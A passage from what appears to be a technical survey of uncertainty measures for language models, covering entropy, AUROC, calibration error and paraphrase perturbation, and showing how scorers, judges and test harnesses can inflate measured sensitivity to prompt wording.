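The grouping usually relies on a model that tests for entailment in both directions or a language model that sorts the responses, and mistakes in the grouping change the result. Grouping also ignores how far apart the meanings are, so "Queens" and "New York City" count as no closer than "Queens" and "Vienna". *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the variance of the responses' embeddings instead of grouping them, so responses with similar meanings count as close.

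### Accuracy at different levels of uncertainty

An evaluator needs a benchmark with known answers to find out whether an uncertainty measure is useful. The simplest check is to sort the questions into bands by entropy and calculate the accuracy within each band. Suppose models C and D each answer ten questions and get eight right. When each model's answers are ranked from lowest to highest entropy, C's errors are 8th and 10th, and D's are 3rd and 8th. C's accuracy is 100% in the lower-entropy half and 60% in the higher-entropy half, while D's is 80% in both. D's entropy therefore does not help anyone decide which answers to check.

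A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every possible uncertainty cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, starting with those it is least uncertain about, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Coverage | Risk for C | Risk for D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% | 17% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

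C and D have the same accuracy, but if a person handles the four most uncertain questions, C makes no errors on the other six and D makes one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Each model here has two errors and eight correct answers, which makes 16 pairs. The error has higher uncertainty in 15 pairs for C and in 8 for D, so C's AUROC is 0.94 and D's is 0.50, which is chance level.

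Risk depends on overall accuracy as well as on the ranking. A model that is 95% accurate but flags its errors no better than chance has an expected risk of 5% at every level of coverage, which is lower than C's risk at 80% coverage. The area under an accuracy–rejection curve, a common summary of the same information, also depends on overall accuracy, as do composite scores that include entropy alongside accuracy.

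AUROC does not directly measure accuracy, and the two need not rise together. Ayadi and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with versions compressed by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. On TriviaQA, a trivia question set, accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits in the model, but the AUROC of token entropy was highest for moderately sized models with 4 bits per parameter. When the researchers added typos, slang and similar noise to the questions, several 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model also flagged errors better than the uncompressed original, at similar accuracy.

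Those models are not necessarily easier to supervise, because each AUROC is based on that model's own errors. If a stronger model no longer makes the errors that are easy to spot, its remaining errors may be harder to flag, and its AUROC can fall even though it gets fewer questions wrong at every level of coverage.

### Calibration error

AUROC depends only on how an uncertainty measure ranks answers, so the measure can have any scale. Calibration requires a confidence between 0 and 1 to compare with the success rate. One such confidence is the share of repeated runs that gave the most common answer, which is 0.7 for the 7–2–1 split.

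Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 35 are right. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10, although average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%. (For the probabilities of single tokens, there are competing definitions of calibration error.)

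A low ECE does not mean that the confidence is informative. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that assigned a confidence of 0.5 to every answer had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another used each question's true success rate as the confidence for all ten answers, so it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

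The second estimator is less artificial than it sounds, because entropy has the same limitation. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the user received the answer that came up seven times or the one that came up once.

### How many samples are enough?

Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average, because rare answers often fail to appear. If a model's true answer probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.58. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, all five samples will be wrong in 59% of cases, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. Comparisons between models therefore need equal numbers of samples.

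Five samples also allow only seven possible values of answer entropy, one for each way of splitting five answers into groups, so many questions tie at zero. An operator who wants the model to answer only its safest 40% of questions can't select them by entropy if 70% have an entropy of zero.

Even so, five samples carry some information. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI and two Anthropic models five times on each of 130 prompts. All four models have since been superseded. The AUROC of answer entropy ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, so the 95% interval for its AUROC is wide, from 0.514 to 0.768.

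The results also differed by task. The AUROC was 0.680 on grade-school arithmetic from GSM8K, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 0.963 on instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure overstates how useful entropy is, because Arana and colleagues computed entropy for those instructions from whether the outputs satisfied the constraint, which was also the criterion for correctness. A user who can run that check can find the errors directly, without entropy.

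The paper also compared answer entropy with semantic entropy and found no reliable difference. However, its version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after standardizing number formats, so the two measures were nearly identical. The comparison has little bearing on free-text answers, where grouping by meaning matters most.

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied grading, where it is unclear whether the answer is only the mark or also the reasons for it. They had 14 language models mark students' work on 14 questions, with five samples per piece of work, and most of the marks ran from 0 to 3. Each sample contained a mark and, under two of the three prompting methods, the reasons for it. Among 14 uncertainty measures, the entropy of the marks had the best average rank for AUROC. Semantic entropy based on the written reasons had the worst,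 and those reasons can differ in many ways that don't affect the mark.

This ranking has exceptions. On the two public datasets, measures based on the similarity of the reasons did better than measures based on the marks when the marker was Gemini 3 Flash, the best on average, but worse when it was the weakest model. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasons are coherent enough for their differences to be informative.

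They also raised the number of samples from two to five, and tested how much each measure's value changed at each step and how well the step preserved the ranking of the students' answers. Entropy of the marks ranked fairly near the top for stability on both tests. The steadiest measures were based on how many words the responses shared, and semantic entropy was the least steady on both tests. Its grouping of rationales could explain this. If every rationale forms its own group, semantic entropy is the logarithm of the number of samples, which rises by 58% from two samples to three and by another 26% from three to four.

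Li and colleagues report average ranks. These show which measures settle fastest, but not whether five samples are enough for any of them. A measure can also settle quickly because it hardly responds to anything. The ranking varied much more between models than between questions or prompts, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

### Separating the effect of wording from the random draw

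Repeated runs of one wording can't reveal uncertainty that appears only when the question is reworded. If W is the wording and A the answer, the entropy of the answers pooled over all wordings divides exactly into two parts:

H(A) = average of H(A | W) + I(A; W).

The first part is the average entropy within each wording. The second, called mutual information, is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The first section splits variance in the same way. The table shows two models that each answer "1869" and "1896" equally often across two wordings of the Suez Canal question.

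| Behaviour | Pooled entropy | Average within a wording | Information from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording always gives 1869, the other always 1896 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both wordings give each answer half the time | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

An evaluator who repeated only the first wording would find that the first model had no uncertainty at all.

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. It wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Four paraphrases produced "Yes" at 83%, "No" at 97%, "Yes" at 94% and "No" at 95%. If the remaining probability belongs to the opposite answer, the pooled entropy over the five wordings is 0.67 nats. The average entropy within a single wording is 0.26 nats, so the other 0.41, about 60% of the total, comes from differences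 between wordings. The original question alone has an entropy of only 0.28 nats.

As with variance, estimating the two parts takes repeated runs of each wording, and two runs may be too few. Suppose the wording has no effect and a model gives each of two answers half the time. With three wordings and two runs of each, the estimated entropy averages 0.60 across all runs pooled and 0.35 within a wording. The difference of 0.25 would be wrongly attributed to the wording.

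Cox and colleagues make a similar division using variance, and define a prompt sensitivity ratio as

ρ = (U_e + ε) / (U_t + 2ε),

where U_e is the variance between wordings, U_t is the total and ε = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. If a model gives the same answer every time, both variances are zero and the ratio is 0.5. A perfectly stable model thus appears to owe half its uncertainty to the wording. An average of this ratio over many easy questions would say little about sensitivity to prompts.

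The names of the two parts are confusing because they differ between papers. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the problem itself. Cox and colleagues call the part due to wording epistemic, because paraphrasing would not affect a model that understood the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equation with the labels reversed. It varies the question by adding clarifications that each select one possible meaning, so the mutual information reflects ambiguity.

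*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions of uncertainty contradict each other in open-ended conversation. It instead proposes separating ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding. These names are clearer, but the equation still has only two parts, whose meaning depends on what the experimenter varied.

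### Methods that perturb the input

SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, turns this idea into a confidence score. It creates several altered inputs by paraphrasing the question, adding meaningless characters or changing the system message, which is the general instruction that precedes a conversation. It can also change the temperature. The model answers each altered input once, and the confidence in the original answer y₀ is

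c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where s is the similarity between two answers and wᵢ is the similarity between the altered and the original question, so that a poor paraphrase counts for less. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four paraphrases gave the original answer, and the confidence was 0.50.

Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering datasets. SPUQ reduced the ECE by 50% on average compared with the alternatives, and the benefit of extra samples levelled off at about five. The correlation between confidence and accuracy also improved, which matters because a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a method is better at identifying errors. Language models are often overconfident, so any change that makes their answers vary more will lower their confidence and probably the ECE. Gao and colleagues found that raising the temperature tended to lower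 the ECE, so the improvement isn't entirely due to rewording.

Cox and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. With a budget of six responses per question, they either sampled one wording six times or sampled six paraphrases once each. Using paraphrases detected errors better on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without reducing accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they measured AUROC. Both approaches use the same number of answers, so the advantage comes from spreading the samples across different wordings, although this also requires producing the paraphrases.

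There is a mathematical argument for why this should work. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, consider a true function f* and a model's approximation f̂ of it. They change the input by small random steps of size σ in directions that leave f* unchanged, just as a paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged. For small steps,

variance of f̂ ≈ σ² × ‖∇f̂‖² × sin²θ,

where ∇f̂ shows how the model's output responds to changes in the input, and θ is the angle between that direction and the corresponding direction for the truth. If the output varies, the model is responding to something that makes no difference to the correct answer. The reverse does not hold. If f̂ were f* plus 5, θ would be zero and the variance would vanish, although the model would be wrong everywhere.

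Song and colleagues propose Inv-Entropy, which works in the opposite direction from the other measures. It starts from a response and calculates how widely spread the questions that could have led to it are, using the similarities among the questions and among the responses. The model answers each perturbed question several times so that the measure also captures randomness in sampling. Song and colleagues report that Inv-Entropy identifies errors better than existing semantic measures.

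However, if the similarity measure rated the original question and its n perturbations as identical in meaning, as it should for perfect paraphrases, Inv-Entropy would equal log(n + 1) whatever the model answered. The method therefore depends on perturbations that the similarity measure scores as different. Consistent with this, it improved with a more varied set, which Song and colleagues made by replacing keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deleting others, and recombining pieces of the resulting sentences. Some of those changes can alter the correct answer. In models that also process video, sound and three-dimensional shapes, *Uncertainty-o* (2025) found that perturbations that preserved the meaning revealed uncertainty better on average than those that changed it.

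Testing with tables avoids the problem of faulty paraphrases. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) presents the same table in several formats and measures whether the answers agree. Changing the format doesn't change the content, so a disagreement can't come from a changed question.

### Ambiguous questions

Entropy can be misleading in both directions when a question is ambiguous. A model that answers "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" with Spain, Australia and South Africa in turn has high entropy, but each answer is correct for a different sport. If it always answers Spain, its entropy is zero, so a user who meant rugby gets no warning that the answer is wrong.

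Hou and colleagues tried to measure ambiguity directly. For a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes several clarifications, for example that the country is the United States. The model under test then answers each clarified question ten times. If the answers depend on the clarification, the mutual information between clarification and answer is high, and the original question was probably ambiguous. Uncertainty that remains within each clarified question suggests that the model under test lacks the knowledge to answer.

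They tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked the ambiguous questions. Here AUROC measures how well a score distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. Semantic entropy reached 0.549 and asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous reached 0.550, both barely above chance. Mutual information reached 0.717 with clarifications by GPT-4 and 0.898 with clarifications written by people. The last figure is an upper bound rather than the result of a usable method, because anyone who has written out the possible meanings already knows the question is ambiguous. The gap between 0.717 and 0.898 suggests that finding the possible meanings was the main difficulty. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after consulting at least one Wikipedia page.

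The method reached an AUROC of 0.813 with a model's clarifications on a dataset of instructions that Hou and colleagues had made obviously ambiguous. This is some evidence that the method works when ambiguity is easy to see, though people need the least help in those cases.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source of the uncertainty from the answers alone, without changing the question, which takes less computation. In the World Cup example, three answers that are each right for a different sport would suggest that the question is ambiguous. Three unrelated dates for the opening of a canal would suggest that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

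### Does confidence survive rewording?

The measures described so far treat changes in the answer as a sign of uncertainty. The confidence score that a model or an additional program gives for a single answer can also change with the wording. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, and introduced three measures, none of which requires correct answers.

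Robustness is measured by asking the same question with ten versions of the instruction. It is one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence, counting only the versions that produced equivalent answers. Stability and sensitivity are calculated from ten answers to each question, all sampled with the same instruction. Stability is one minus the standard deviation of the confidence among answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity is high if the confidence differs more between the most common answer and the least common one than it does among repeats of the most common answer.

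The table gives averages over all the models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, for five of the ten methods.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probability that the model judges its answer true | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
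| Classifier that reads the internal state after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Confidence mostly stayed stable when the instruction changed, but it also mostly didn't respond when the meaning of the answer changed. The classifier that reads the model's state after the question is a real version of the simulated estimator that ignores the answer, because it calculates confidence before the answer exists. It had the best average ranking across all the measures, even though it can't respond to changes in the answer.

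A confidence score that hardly changes is highly robust even when it is wrong. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the confidence that models stated in words had a robustness of 0.98 but an ECE of 0.61, meaning it was poorly calibrated under every version of the instruction.

Sensitivity is harder to interpret. Two different wrong answers should both get low confidence, so an ideal estimator would not always score them differently. The measure also counts a difference in either direction, including higher confidence in the worse answer. In the simulation, an estimator that chose between 0 and 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18 but a stability of only 0.72. The real methods with similar sensitivity and a stability above 0.9 are therefore probably responding to the answer and not just producing noise.

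Robustness, stability and sensitivity correlated at most mildly with ECE and AUROC, and no confidence measure, old or new, correlated meaningfully with the model's accuracy. Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, but not consistently. Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling, so the results do not show how SPUQ's confidence scores or answer entropy would behave.

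### Errors that the model repeats

No measure based on variation can detect an error that a model repeats on every run. This can happen when the model has learned something false, and its entropy is then zero. In Arana and colleagues' results, correct answers were heavily concentrated at zero entropy, while errors were spread widely around 0.5.

The AUROC allows a rough estimate of how many errors had zero entropy, meaning that all five answers were identical, because such an error can at best tie with a correct answer. If 90% of correct answers had zero entropy, the AUROC of 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions implies that between 54% and 63% of the errors did too. For the arithmetic problems, the range is 49% to 58%. If only 80% of correct answers had zero entropy, the ranges widen to 36–57% and 30–53%. These figures rest on 50 questions of each kind and on an assumed share, but they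 suggest that a third to two-thirds of the errors came with five identical answers, so withholding every answer on which the runs disagreed would not have caught them.

Semantic entropy did even worse in tests of an older model, GPT-3.5. Song and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.518 on MMLU to 0.679 on SciQ. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the model's wrong answers are about as consistent as its correct ones.

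Rewording can expose some of these errors, as in the Jay-Z example, but not all. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) says that perturbation adds information about epistemic uncertainty, which repeated sampling of one prompt largely misses. Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 suggest how much it can add. The model got 6.0% of GSM8K questions wrong in the original wording and 3.5% wrong in every wording, so it answered correctly under at least one paraphrase for about 40% of its original errors. For the other 60%, the wrong answers may still have differed between wordings, which would have raised the entropy. Where they were all the same, only a source outside the model's own answers could have revealed the mistake.

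## How much instability comes from the scoring procedure

Every measure of how often a model's answers change depends on a scorer's labels, so a scoring error can make an answer appear to change when it didn't. Suppose one wording of a question ends with "Give only the letter" and another ends with "Explain your choice." A model that picks the correct option, B, both times might write "B" for the first and "The answer is B, because..." for the second. A program that reads only the first character will mark the first response correct and the second one wrong. If this happens on many items, the benchmark will show a large difference in accuracy between the two wordings even though the model's answers never changed.

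### Rigid scoring against a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring procedure. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the response and decides whether the response matches the reference. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

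They also measured whether different templates rank the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order. Both columns cover the same models, seven in the MATH row and four in every other row.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
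| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result suggests that a scorer can be steady without being a language model. The conventional scorer for MATH simplifies expressions and tests whether they are mathematically equivalent. The conventional scorer for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the conventional scorer takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, while the judge scores the text that the model wrote. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore shows that the option probabilities depend on the template far more than the written answers do. It does not show that a scorer misread answers that had stayed the same.

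### Steady averages and changing answers

The same paper provides the strongest evidence that scoring does not explain all of the instability. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues regard this as high agreement, but the template still determined whether the model was right on the other 27% of questions. Random sampling did not cause these differences, because they used deterministic decoding.

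Marking errors probably explain little of the GPQA Diamond result, because the students who marked the answers agreed closely and a majority vote settled their disagreements. They agreed less on NarrativeQA, so some of the apparent changes there may come from marking errors.

A standard deviation of 0.005 is compatible with many changed answers. The students' labels for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge had an agreement coefficient (Fleiss' kappa) of κ = 0.77 across templates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If p is the model's accuracy, the share of items whose correctness differs between two randomly chosen templates is

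d = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p).

With p = 0.90, this gives about 0.04. By the earlier formula for chance spread, flips at that rate on 1,000 questions would produce a standard deviation of √(0.04 / 2,000), or about 0.0045, even if no template had an overall advantage. The average is therefore about as steady as we would expect if the flips cancelled out.

Hua and colleagues make a good case that average accuracy on these benchmarks depends much less on the template than earlier work suggested. Their data don't support the same conclusion about individual answers, and the item-level flips that Faghih and colleagues found are evidence against it.

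### A scorer that reads the first character

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) provide a cleaner test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, because they scored the same stored responses in more than one way. They evaluated 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five wordings and 500 questions per benchmark. Their results on scoring come from five of these models.

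The default scorer took the first character of the response if it was a valid option letter, and otherwise looked for a letter alone on a line. One prompt wording asked the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. On ARC-Challenge, this wording appeared to reduce accuracy by 72–88%, depending on the model. All five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a sign that something is wrong with the scoring.

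Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two fixes. The first searched the stored text for phrases such as "Final answer: C". The second added "Final answer:" to the end of the model's reasoning and made the model produce one letter. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Other four wordings | Step by step, first character | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
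| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Mean | 79.6 | 14.2 | 75.5 | 80.8 |

The phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy, and the forced letter recovered 102.7%. (The paper averages these two figures differently; calculated from the means in the table, the second is 102.0%.) A recovery above 100% means the models did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the other wordings, even though the original scores suggested a collapse.

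Only the phrase search is strictly rescoring, because the forced letter requires new output from the model. The forced letter may also give credit for an answer the model had not reached when it hit the length limit. But the phrase search makes errors too. Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes repeated a letter over and over, and the search then picked up the wrong letter. This helps explain why the model's accuracy differs by nearly 19 points between the two repairs.

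Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded the step-by-step wording when they measured spread. Including it would have given each of these five models a spread of more than 50 points on ARC-Challenge, nearly all of it due to the scorer. Across the other four wordings, they found no reliable relation between model size and spread among ten models. The correlations on the five benchmarks ranged from −0.24 to 0.47. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate relation.

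Scoring errors may also affect these remaining spreads. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a spread of 91.6 points. Its accuracy under at least one wording was therefore 8.4% or less, although guessing would give about 50%. This model reasons before it answers, and the limit for ordinary answers was 32 tokens, so it was probably often cut off before it finished answering. Without this model, the correlation between size and spread on SST-2 falls from 0.26 to about 0.12, so the negative finding doesn't depend on this model.

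### Two definitions of confidence

The scoring procedure also affects calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, under two definitions of confidence. The first is the probability of the chosen letter as the first token, and the second divides that probability by the total for all valid letters. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.09 to "B", 0.01 to the other valid letters combined, and 0.90 to words such as "The". Its confidence in B is 0.09 by the first definition and 0.90 by the second.

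Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and wording, the two versions of the calibration error differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B with one wording of SST-2, where the error was 0.891 in the first version and 0.066 in the second. If a paper names the measure without defining it, readers can't tell whether such a model is well or badly calibrated.

When a model states its confidence in words, a program has to extract it from the text, and this step can also fail. Under one wording, the program found a number in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's statements about SST-2. For most other combinations of benchmark and wording, it found one in at least 80% of statements. Averaging these rates would hide the failure, and calculating calibration only from the readable statements would leave out nearly all the data for that combination.

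### What happens to unreadable answers

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the scoring programs of eight benchmarks for models that take both images and text. When these programs find no answer in a response, some choose an option at random, some choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response, and one counts the response as "yes". In one example, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." The benchmark's program matched this to "Yes" by spelling and marked it correct.

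They then rescored the same stored responses to 1,670 questions about industrial defects. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% when the program chose the closest spelling and 44.4% when it counted unreadable answers as wrong. Under the same two rules, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models always answered with a clear letter, so their scores did not change.

Neither rule was accurate. Reviewers who could not see the correct answers checked 110 of the unreadable responses and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. The stricter rule marked some correct answers as wrong, since in 17% of these cases the model had given the correct answer in words such as "No."

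When a scoring program can't read an answer and picks an option at random, an item can flip between correct and incorrect even if the model's output is identical. With four options, two random picks differ in correctness 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of the time. Gemma-4-E4B gave no readable answer to 27% of the questions in MMMU, a college-level benchmark scored with this random fallback. If all of those questions had four options, scoring the same responses twice would flip about 10% of the benchmark's items, unless the program fixed its random seed. A fallback that always counts unreadable answers as "yes" can instead hide real changes in what the model wrote.

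Leaving unreadable answers out of the calculation can also inflate accuracy. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a model that gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Its accuracy was 100% on the readable answers but 0.2% on all questions.

The scoring procedure can also change which model looks better. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a pattern-matching scorer ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but a judge and human markers both ranked Qwen-3-32B higher.

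### How stable are the judges?

A judge avoids many of these failures but can introduce instability. If each item is asked in 12 wordings and the judge mislabels 1% of responses at random, a model that is always right will appear inconsistent on about 11% of items (1 − 0.99¹²), while its average accuracy will fall by only one point.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to judge 200 responses ten times each at temperature zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a single response had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the repeats. The average scores varied less, with 95% intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Averaging over 200 responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035, which corresponds to an interval about 0.014 wide.

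Dalerci and colleagues had three language models from different companies judge the same 200 responses. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times as large as that between repeats by one judge. GPT-4o mini was the strictest on 90% of responses when judging whether an answer kept to its source, and it often required explicit support where another judge accepted an inference.

A judge creates flips if it reacts to the style of a response, since different wordings tend to produce different styles. If it is equally strict about every wording, it changes a model's average but does not create flips. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four judges react to style. They changed the layout or phrasing of responses without changing the content, and also submitted identical copies. The table shows the percentage of scores that matched the expected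 score, averaged over the judges and, for layout, over three kinds of change.

| Material judged | Identical copies | Changed layout | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE, student essays scored from 1 to 6 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| HarmBench, harmful or harmless responses | 68.2 | 55.6 | 71.7 |
| FORTRESS, security-related responses | 83.3 | 78.3 | 57.5 |

No judge was reliable on all the benchmarks. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than paraphrases do, which was true on two of these three benchmarks. However, a judge can fail these tests by being consistently too strict, so its scores on identical copies are a better baseline than 100%. Compared with that baseline, layout changes lowered scores by about 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS, and did not lower them on PERSUADE. Most of the tests used about ten items, so even the larger differences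 are uncertain.

Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording them without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated this effect from random variation by having 25 judges assess each of 880 items four times, twice under each of two wordings. They subtracted each judge's rate of agreement with itself under the same wording from its rate across the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5.

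The subtraction doesn't work for very noisy judges, because rewording can't lower their agreement much further. One judge appeared less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent program, because it disagreed with itself so often there. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose agreement with themselves is below 90%. They also withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark because one of its instructions had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

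Hua and colleagues kept their judge's instructions fixed across all 12 templates, so sensitivity to those instructions can't have affected their comparison between templates. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got similar results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.005 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 0.020 when it judged its own answers.

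### When the test program changes the answers

A benchmark for agents also has a harness, the program that passes information between the model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much the harness can affect a frontier model's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a player needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

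The lower score came from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

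The harness also changed how much Astra's score appeared to depend on the effort setting. Across six effort levels, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. (Scores near 100% have little room to vary.) ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fairer way to compare companies' models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

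Rescoring can correct a misread answer, but it could not raise the Standard runs to 99.9%, because the harness changes which information the model retains and therefore what it does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation.

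### Rescoring the same outputs

For misread answers, an experimenter can separate scorer error from model instability by rescoring the same outputs with a different scorer. This requires storing the full text of every response for each item, wording and run. The experimenter then applies the original scorer and at least one that is more tolerant to all the responses, and counts unreadable answers separately for each wording. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) also records whether a pattern match or a judge produced each verdict, so readers can distinguish strict scores from those rescued by the judge.

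People should then read a sample of responses, including cases where the scorers disagree and some where they agree. Hasan and Lwowski offer a good method for this. Their readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or any scorer's result. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or noted that it had chosen none or contradicted itself. Two readers agreed on 38 of 40 responses, and a judge given the same task agreed with the human label on 127 of 130. To study instability, the sample should also include many items that appeared to flip.

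The experimenter next calculates the flip rate or spread again from each set of labels. If the tolerant scorer is a judge, it should assess each response twice, to show how much of the remaining flipping is its own noise. Let o be the flip rate between two wordings according to the judge, and r the rate at which the judge's two verdicts on the same response differ. If the judge's errors are independent and equally common for right and wrong answers, the corrected flip rate is

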